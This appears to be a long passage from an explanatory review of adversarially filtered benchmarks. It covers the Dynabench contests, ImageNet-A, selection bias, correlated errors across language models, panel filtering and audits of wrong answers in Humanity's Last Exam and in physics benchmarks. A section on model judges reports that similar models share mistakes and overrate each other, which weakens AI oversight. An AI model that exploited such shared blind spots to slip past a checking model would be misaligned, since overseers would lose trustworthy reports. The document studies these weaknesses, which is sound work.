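This only partly answers Kaushik and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues found an improvement on questions that nobody had written to fool a model, but those questions were about passages the model had already been trained on, with roughly 700 training items per passage. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from. The BERT sets in the randomised study had only about three questions per passage, spread over thousands of passages. Many rounds of attack can evidently make a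 model more reliable on a narrow subject. Doing the same for language in general would require far more data, and nobody has tested whether the advantage would last at that scale.

The advantage also shrank when the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on each of the three finished datasets. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the data from the retrained model's group than with ordinary data, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1%.

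### The Dynabench platform

Both studies used Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers built for people to attack live models online. Three language specialists used it for a contest in 2022 (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*). They wrote 100 questions against a strong question-answering model and, by their own count, fooled it 55 times, but Dynabench recorded only 45 of those successes.

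The word-overlap score caused most of the disagreements. One writer asked what a film producer was working on, and the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The model left out the first three words and so named the wrong film. Its answer still scored far above 40%, so Dynabench counted it as correct. The writers learned to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers by asking for things like the "full location" of a story.

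A specialist working alone took about 26 minutes per successful question. Groups needed even more working time per success because they spent much of it debating questions. The crowdworkers who wrote questions against RoBERTa for *Beat the AI* had spent about 11 minutes on a task of up to five questions. The 2022 model was stronger, so this is some evidence that failures had become harder to find, although three specialists are too few for a firm comparison. The specialists also considered many of their successful questions unnatural and probably unhelpful for real uses.

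Facebook no longer runs *Dynabench*. Facebook Research's code page for it directs developers to a new version at MLCommons, an association that also runs speed tests for machine-learning hardware. MLCommons set up a working group to develop the platform for broader uses, including comparing datasets and methods of preparing data as well as models.

Language models can now write the inputs too. In *VAULT* (2025), Llama 4 Scout writes hypotheses meant to make a small RoBERTa model fail. Three other language models then check the labels, and the filtered version keeps an item only if all three agree. Each attempt is much cheaper than paying a person, but if all three checkers make the same mistake, the wrong label enters the dataset as the reference label.

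## Whether failures repeat in other runs and other models

All of these methods keep an input because a model got it wrong, often only once. Such a mistake may be an accident, so it is more informative if it happens again in a new copy of the same model or in a different model.

### Running the same model again

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time it processes the same picture, but its mistakes can still be accidents of training. Training starts from random values and uses the pictures in random order, so two networks with the same design end up slightly different. Language models can also change their answers from one attempt to the next, because they usually choose words partly at random.

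Let p be the probability that a model fails on a given item, taken over all such training runs or attempts. A filter that keeps every failure keeps the item with probability p. If a second attempt is independent of the first, the model fails both times with probability p². The share of kept items that fail again is therefore

repeat rate = E[p²] / E[p],

where E means the average over the candidate pool.

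Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains 1,000 hard ones with p = 0.9 and 9,000 easy ones with p = 0.02.

| | Items | Expected to fail once | Expected to fail twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | 3.6 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,080 | 813.6 |

The model fails on 10.8% of the pool in the first run. The filter keeps these 1,080 items, and the model fails on about 75% of them when it is run again. Most of the items it then gets right are among the 180 easy ones, of which only about four fail twice.

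The repeat rate also equals E[p] + Var(p)/E[p], where Var(p) is the variance of p across the pool. It would be only 10.8% if every item had the same 10.8% chance of failure, since the filter would then have selected items purely by chance, and 100% if the model always failed on some items and never on the rest.

A filter can raise the repeat rate by requiring more than one failure. In the example, items that fail twice fail a third time with probability E[p³]/E[p²], or about 90%. ImageNet-A's filter was stricter and favours stable failures, although its two networks and ten crops per picture were not independent attempts. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50, it got only 2.17% of the pictures right, so about 98% of the failures recurred. Failures that happened by chance alone would have recurred far less often, given that the filter kept only 11% of the dragonfly photographs.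 Wrong labels, which count as failures in almost every run, account for some of the 98%.

### Selecting on a noisy measurement

When people select items by a noisy measurement, it exaggerates how extreme those items are, as in the example's drop from 100% to 75%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the same problem in ImageNet-v2, a test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built to replicate ImageNet's own. The noise there came from people's judgements, not a model's.

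Recht's team wanted the new pictures to be as clear as the old ones. They asked about ten annotators to check each picture, to estimate its selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that it shows the labelled class. They then picked new pictures from Flickr whose frequencies matched those in ImageNet. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the flaw with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with the fair coins that also landed heads every time, about one fair coin in 1,024. Both groups have the same record, but the fair coins will average five heads in their next ten flips. Similarly, the Flickr pool probably contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet did, so a high score was more likely to be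 luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

They also built a simple mathematical model of the matching. If n annotators judge each picture, the selection frequencies in the finished set are a mixture of two distributions. A share n/(n + α + β) follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool, which the numbers α and β describe. With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, about 29% of the set is no clearer than unmatched pictures. That share shrinks as annotators are added but never reaches zero.

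To check this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each picture. ImageNet-v2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than ImageNet in the original measurements (73% against 71%), but a lower one in the new measurements (80.7% against 85.2%). After they corrected for the bias, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 percentage points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements per picture, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as the theory predicts.

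The noise made the ImageNet-v2 pictures harder than intended, while a filter that keeps failures makes pictures look harder than they are. Measuring the selected items again, with data not used to select them, corrects both problems.

### Agreement between two models

With two different models, the share of failures that transfer can be misleading, because a weak model fails on a large share of any set. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of inputs that two models both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share is

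c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose that model A gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, model B gets 800 right, and both fail on the same 80. Both succeed on 780, so c_obs is (780 + 80)/1,000 = 0.86. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and κ is 0.12/0.26, or about 0.46. Because B makes twice as many mistakes as A, κ could be at most about 0.62 here, which it would reach if B failed on every picture that A did.

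The example also shows why shared errors matter when one model checks another. B is right on 80% of all pictures but on only 20% of those A gets wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image networks, all trained on ImageNet, with each other and with people. Three of the four tests used artificial pictures: line drawings, silhouettes, and objects with the texture of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In those three, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other, although people were more accurate. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. On the pictures with swapped textures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people.

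This helps explain why other models share so many of ResNet-50's failures. DenseNet-121, which played no part in building ImageNet-A, gets only about 2% of it right. Models that agree on altered pictures don't necessarily agree on ordinary photographs, but here the two kinds of evidence are consistent. The low agreement with people is consistent too, since people recognise most of the pictures in ImageNet-A.

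### Language models that make the same mistakes

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A stricter test for multiple-choice questions is how often two models choose the same wrong option.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used the published answers of more than 350 models to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and from a harder set based on it. In one group of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another group of 349, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

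Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, finding that more accurate models were more alike. They measured similarity with CAPA, which keeps the formula for κ but uses the probability each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is calculated as if both models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.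 The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers.

Faulty reference labels may explain part of the trend. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both choose the true answer, and the comparison will count this as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their errors. Faulty labels can't account for all of the agreement, though, because weaker models also agree well above chance.

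*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. If the models' mistakes were independent, all 37 would fail on only about three questions, even if each model got 80% of the questions wrong. On some of the 160 questions, every model chose the same wrong answer.

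### Using one model to check another

Developers often use a model to judge answers when they have no reference answers. Kim and colleagues tested this setup by using the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge then accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and another model on 60%, both are wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer on 9%. The model loses five points for right answers that the judge rejects and gains nine for shared mistakes, so its measured accuracy is 64%. In the study, judges consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

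Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the reference answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this arose because better models also resembled the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against the Llama's 51%).

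The study is correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

Voting among several models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 models made independent mistakes and were each right 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

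These results mean that a second model can fail to catch many of the first model's failures, even if it is accurate overall and comes from another company. They also suggest that an input chosen because one language model got it wrong is likely to be hard for others.

### Eighteen filter models compared

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much it matters which model does the filtering. The choice might matter little if models share many failures. They used 18 filter models and four datasets: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models ranged from a very small one, which scored 60.2% on MNLI, to a large version of DeBERTa, which scored 90.8%.

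The researchers adapted AFLite so that its simple classifiers learned only from training data and then filtered a separate evaluation set. Each of the 18 models, partly trained, provided the features for one filtered version of every evaluation set. The researchers then trained all 18 models again, this time fully, and tested each on every version. They repeated both kinds of training three times and averaged the results.

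Stronger filter models generally produced sets that were harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After the strongest DeBERTa had filtered it, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. Filtering affected the two common-sense datasets less, and most models stayed well above chance on them. On three of the datasets, though, the very weakest models did slightly better as the filter model got stronger, perhaps because a strong filter removes some items that only weak models find hard.

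The ranking of the models also changed with the filter model, especially on SNLI and MNLI with strong filters. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the ranking may have become mostly noise. After strong filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on those two datasets, so a few more correct answers could move a model up several places. Noise is probably a large part of the explanation, because strong models still tended to rank above weak ones on the common-sense datasets, where scores stayed further apart.

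Almost every model dropped several places in the ranking on a set filtered with its own base model, the general-purpose network from which developers train versions for particular tasks. None rose, and the weakest models couldn't drop because they were already last. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. The filter and the tested model were separately trained copies, so the failures carried over from one training run to another, as ResNet-50's did. A leaderboard built on such a set would put models related to the filter model at a disadvantage.

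The filtered sets also contained more items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MNLI item, and the datasets include an item only if at least three of them agreed. Agreement was high among the items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever model it used. Among the items it kept, agreement fell as the filter model got stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that using several filter models together might spread the disadvantage more fairly but would not fix this problem, because filtering with any of their models left a higher share of disputed items.

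They found similar patterns in data that people had written to fool a live model, though they had far fewer filter models to compare. They trained the models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. Most scored close to chance on the second and third rounds, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, the filter model for those rounds, scored markedly below chance, so it must have been repeating specific mistakes.

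### Accuracy near the filter model's own level

Failures can transfer differently to weaker and stronger models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on many sets of unusual pictures. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNet-v2, and the relationship was close to linear after both accuracies were suitably rescaled.

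When accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes, the line bends sharply at ResNet-50's level. Classifiers below that level score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above it the line rises steeply. The bend occurs because the filter removed the pictures that ResNet-50 could classify. Weaker networks trained on the same data can classify few of the remaining pictures, but a slightly better network can classify some that ResNet-50 narrowly misclassified.

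A gain on ImageNet-A can therefore overstate a method's benefit. Taori and colleagues recommend comparing a classifier with others of the same ordinary accuracy. They define its effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary pictures, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unusual ones, and β(acc₁) is what a standard classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would score on the unusual ones. Near the bend, β rises so fast that a small improvement on ordinary pictures predicts a large one on ImageNet-A. Some of the gain from adding layers to ResNet-50, for instance, may simply reflect better classification in general.

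Weaker models don't always share a stronger model's failures. AlexNet, which is much less accurate than ResNet-50, gets only 1.77% of ImageNet-A right, yet it beat CLIP on ImageNet-Hard, which was filtered using CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a language dataset on which BERT's errors did not reliably transfer to GPT-1, a weaker model. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned from the same labelled pictures, whereas CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and BERT and GPT-1 differ in design and training. Whether two models share failures may depend more on similar training than on relative strength, but these cases are too few to be sure.

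### Filtering with a panel of models

Some recent benchmarks filter items with a panel of models instead of one. MMLU-Pro excludes MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, includes only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved. With a panel, the selection depends less on any one model's weaknesses, but each model still influences which items remain.

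In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proved that a member's own vote cannot raise its score on the kept items, as long as the answers used for voting are also the ones scored. The proof compares the panel with the same panel after an outside model replaces the member. This swap changes whether an item is kept only if the other members are exactly one vote short of removing it and the two models disagree.

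In a small example similar to one of Li's, models A, B, C and D form the panel, and a task stays if fewer than two of them solve it. Model U is outside the panel and could take A's place.

| Task | Solved by B, C or D | Solved by A | Solved by U | Kept if A votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | One | No | Yes | Yes | No |
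| 4 | One | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | All three | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If A votes, tasks 1, 2 and 3 remain, and A has solved one of them. If U votes, tasks 1, 2 and 4 remain, and A has solved two. A's vote keeps task 3, which A failed, and removes task 4, which A solved.

In general, let H be the set of items kept when the member votes and |H| its size. Let e be the number of items kept only when the member votes, and l the number kept only when the outside model votes. If s is the member's score on the second set, its vote costs it

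[e·s + l·(1 − s)] / |H|.

No part of this can be negative for any panel, threshold or set of items. In the example, e and l are both 1, s is 2/3 and |H| is 3, so the value is 1/3.

To measure how much being on the panel lowers a model's score in practice, Li drew random panels from archived results and applied the published rules. He compared each member's score when an outside model replaced it with its score when the same outside model replaced a different member.

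| Benchmark | Panel size | Average cost to a member |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

On BigCodeBench, each doubling of the panel's size roughly halved the cost. On MMLU, the cost fell more slowly as the panel grew.

Li also checked how much of the loss carried over to answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with a detailed description and one with a short instruction. When panels of eight voted with their answers to the detailed version, members lost 4.05 points on those answers but only 1.24 points on their answers to the short version. Across panel sizes, and with the versions swapped, about a third of the loss carried over. The rest seems to have come from failures that depended on the task's wording or on chance.

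Filtering can also disadvantage models related to those that voted on which tasks to keep. Li compared panels of eight in which four members belonged to one family, such as Qwen or Llama, with panels in which only one did. Other models from that family, which had never voted, did 0.66 points worse on the tasks kept by the panels with four members from the family, relative to similar models from other families. This is the same kind of disadvantage that Phang and colleagues found, but much smaller.

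### The order of models on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is harder to analyse because the filter models' votes are not available and people reviewed the questions after the filtering. Li matched questions by their text and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 survived both steps. Five of the eight filter models had archived results on the original questions. On the surviving questions, these five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than their overall accuracy would suggest, judging by similar models that had not voted. The differences ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of 1.06 for Yi-6B.

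A second comparison, on MMLU-Pro's own rewritten questions, gave a similar average loss of 1.57 points. But about 14% of randomly chosen groups of non-voting models showed a loss at least that large, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

Li then checked whether the filter changed how models ranked. Among the five filter models and 70 others not derived from them, 261 of 2,775 pairs were in the opposite order on the surviving questions, while random selections of the same size reversed 16 to 39 pairs. Most of the reversals were between models that scored close to chance on the surviving questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on them, seven of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce. None of the reversals among the 75 models was large enough to rule out sampling error.

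When Li added 79 models that other developers had derived from the filter models, 36 reversals did pass that test. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, and the Llama-2 family had four of the eight votes.

The surviving questions are also harder than average, and difficulty alone can change the order of models. Li therefore drew comparison sets with the same subjects, estimated difficulty and distribution of correct options. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model, 315 changed order on the surviving questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the comparison sets. The panel's choice of questions plausibly explains this difference, but the comparison sets were still slightly easier, and the later human review may also have contributed.

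## Wrong and disputed labels among the failures

When every model in a large group fails on the same question, the recorded answer may be wrong. Filtering for failures therefore collects labelling mistakes as well as model mistakes, and the proportion of each depends on how good the model is.

### Why better models turn up more faulty labels

Let e be the share of the candidate pool that has a wrong reference label, and let r be the model's true error rate, measured on the correctly labelled items. If the model almost never gives the particular wrong answer on record, the filter keeps nearly all the mislabelled items, a share e of the pool. It also keeps the model's real mistakes, a share (1 − e)r. The mislabelled share of what it keeps is therefore about

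e / (e + (1 − e)r).

In a pool of 10,000 items with e = 3%, this gives:

| True error rate r | Mislabelled items kept | Real mistakes kept | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 2,910 | 9% |
| 3% | 300 | 291 | 51% |
| 1% | 300 | 97 | 76% |

The filter keeps the same 300 mislabelled items each time. Their share of the failures rises because a better model makes fewer real mistakes, and that share passes one half when r falls to about e. A perfect model would still appear to fail on 3% of the pool, entirely because of wrong labels.

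Keeping only the examples that a model fails twice raises the mislabelled share, because it removes accidental failures but hardly any mislabelled examples. If a quarter of the model's real mistakes in the middle row did not recur, the mislabelled share would rise from 51% to 58%.

The model doesn't have to answer the mislabelled items correctly for this to happen, although a good model often will. It only has to avoid repeating the recorded mistake. If it does repeat it on a share q of the mislabelled items, the formula becomes

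e(1 − q) / (e(1 − q) + (1 − e)r).

With q = 20%, the 51% in the middle row falls to 45%. A grading program that rejects right answers has the same effect as a faulty label.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful case because its organisers used the strongest models of the time to filter questions, and several teams have since checked the answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025, when the best models already scored over 90% on MMLU. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on ImageNet-A, was one of the organisers.

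Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the screening in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Specialists wrote short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and the organisers' software tested each draft on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested drafts without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

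Writers made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers, and the finished public set has 2,500. The reviewers did not have to fully check an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

That order of work tends to raise the share of wrong answers among the questions sent for review. If 3% of the 70,000 drafts had a wrong answer and nearly all of those passed, about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions reviewed would have had one, or 16%. The true rate among the drafts is unknown and could well be higher than 3%, since the writers were working at the limit of what specialists know, but many of the attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Whatever the rate, five minutes is not long to find a mistake in a graduate-level derivation.

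In early 2025 GPT-4o scored about 3% on the exam and o1 less than 10%. Both had been used to filter the questions, which partly explains their low scores. About a year later Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the questions without images. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, also without the image questions. In late 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 74.2% for that model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those three models could use tools, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

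### Audits of the exam's answers

FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used human review and AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, gave lower figures. They estimated that experts disagreed with the recorded answer on 15.4% of all questions and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

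Even the lowest of these figures matters a lot for a strong model. If 15.4% of the answers are wrong, they would account for about 16% of the apparent failures of a model with a true error rate of 95%. Fable 5.2 missed only 25.8% of the questions, so the same wrong answers could account for up to 60% of its apparent failures.

In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, whether or not models had failed on them. Outside experts judged each question and answer, the team ran several models on it eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. The other 73% don't all have wrong answers. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain ones were in fields that the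 team couldn't check reliably.

Most of the faulty answers were incorrect, rather than incomplete or badly formatted. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The recorded answer was that tiny rounding differences in the hardware would keep the acceptance rate below 1, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

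These revisions also test the formula's main assumption. On questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, seven models matched the original answers only 8% to 20% of the time, so the original version counted at least 80% of their answers as failures, as the formula requires. After the revisions, the models scored 43% to 52%. In about half of the cases, then, the model was wrong even by the new answer, and the faulty label had hidden a real failure. Correcting labels therefore removes fewer failures than the share of mislabelled questions suggests.

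The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the experts saw answers from several models while making the repairs. Zhai and colleagues treated those answers as supporting evidence, not proof, but an expert unsure of a hard calculation may lean towards an answer that several models agree on.

On the same questions, the models had often been highly confident in answers that the exam marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revisions. Researchers tend to value confident mistakes most among natural adversarial examples, but a capable model's confidence in an answer marked wrong is also a good reason to check the label.

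For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether models can spot mistakes in written reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the exam's text-only physics questions with short answers, leaving out those that tested only recall. Of the remaining 99 questions, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

The team also dropped 11 questions because they were inconsistent, too loosely specified or open to several defensible answers. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The recorded answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard. The 79 questions in the main study included 14 with corrected answers, so between 25 and 27 of the original 99 had some fault. The team hadn't chosen the questions by whether a model failed on them, so about a quarter is a reasonable estimate of the fault rate for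 this kind of physics question.

### The Yale physics audit

A larger audit, also from September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), began from the observation that models did poorly on physics tests although physicists found them very capable in their work. The team, led from Yale University, had physicists check six such tests. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (research-level problems).

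For the first three and HLE-Physics, the reviewers looked only at the questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in the other two. The reviewers attributed each apparent failure to one of three causes. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference answer, a grader error is a right answer that the grading software rejected, and a model error is a real mistake.

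| Test | Questions | Marked wrong every time | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Across the three tests from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent failures were benchmark or grader errors, so a set of natural adversarial examples built from them without a human check would have contained four real model failures.

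The grader errors came mostly from software that compares formulas by rule. When asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the software gave the model no credit.

Some of the benchmark errors are just as obvious. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The question's author made an arithmetic mistake in the last step, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

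Other cases needed more judgement. Physics doctoral students reviewed the questions, and two of them independently classified 196 of the 250. They agreed on 140, and a third review settled the other 56. In 34 of those 56, one reviewer blamed the question or its answer and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the remaining 22, exactly one reviewer blamed the model. Counting all 22 as model errors, in addition to the final 12, would bring the total to only 34 of 250, or 14%.

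That calculation doesn't account for a bias that both reviewers shared. They saw the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI system. A fluent argument that a question lacks some assumption can be persuasive, and few research-level questions state every assumption. The reviewers found fault with 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions, or 43%, without checking the 104 that the model had got right. The Durham team found fault with about a quarter of its sample. It had left out multiple-choice and recall questions, which may explain some of the difference, but the Yale reviewers may also have been quicker to find fault with a question.

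### What the corrected physics scores measure

The researchers then tested GPT-5.6-Sol again with a better grader. They left out the faulty questions in four of the tests, and in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt they repaired the ones they could. The last column below shows the average number of right answers per attempt at the whole set, which is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

| Test | Questions, before and after | Score, before and after | Right answers, before and after |
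|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 26.5, 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 13.0, 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 83.0, 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 95.5, 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30.5, 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% | 22.6, 47.3 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model got credit for far more answers, mainly because the new grader accepted correct ones that the old software had rejected. On HLE-Physics, the number of right answers fell slightly, but the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the researchers had removed 86 questions that the model kept failing.

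The two HLE-Physics scores therefore cover different sets. The 116 questions in the later set are the 104 that GPT-5.6-Sol had already got right at least once, plus 12 on which the reviewers blamed the grader or the model. This selection raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score, the opposite of the effect that ImageNet-A's filter had on ResNet-50's.

Leaving out a question with a wrong answer is still better than scoring it. Ansari and colleagues also point out that the model had solved many of the excluded questions correctly. Correcting those 86 answers and scoring the model on them would show how much of the rise in its score was justified. Other models also improved on the smaller set, though slightly less. Fable 5 rose from 47.0%, almost level with GPT-5.6-Sol, to 75.7%, three points behind it. A gap that small may be chance, but we would expect a gap in that direction after removing one model's failures.

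CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence because the reviewers checked all 50 questions, including those the model had got right. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61%. The 20 sound questions could account for at most 40 percentage points of that, so at least 10 questions' worth of its right answers came from faulty questions. Many of these questions left an assumption unstated, and the model had presumably made the same one as the question's author.

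CritPt's official answers are private, so the reviewers worked out their own for 56 of its 70 challenges. They found 21 faulty challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two. Graded against the reviewers' answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges even before the repairs. It had scored 32.3% on all 70 in an earlier test by Artificial Analysis. Leaving out 14 challenges can't account for the gap, because even if the model had failed all 14 in the earlier test, it would have scored only about 40% on the other 56.

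Most of the gap must come from the official answers, the official grader or the reviewers' answers. The reviewers were allowed to use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves, so some of their answers may share a model's mistakes. Anthropic has separately corrected 31 of the problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, which makes a very large error in the Yale result less likely.

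The audit did find some real failures. In all four attempts at one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out that three diagrams had symmetry factors of 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, it reasoned about the centre of mass of an exploding projectile's fragments by assuming they all landed at the same moment, which wasn't given in the question. A filter is meant to find mistakes like these. A developer can learn more from them than from a score, but with strong models people may have to read a dozen faulty questions to find one.

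### When people disagree about the label

Annotators can disagree about a label without any of them being wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone picks a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people have valid reasons for different labels. More careful annotation can reduce errors caused by misread instructions or slips of the mouse, but it would not remove the variation caused by a sentence with two natural readings.

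Language inference has many such items, including the SNLI pair about the dog, the cat and the treat. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 labels for each item in its ChaosNLI dataset to see how opinions divide. Its SNLI and MNLI items are those on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

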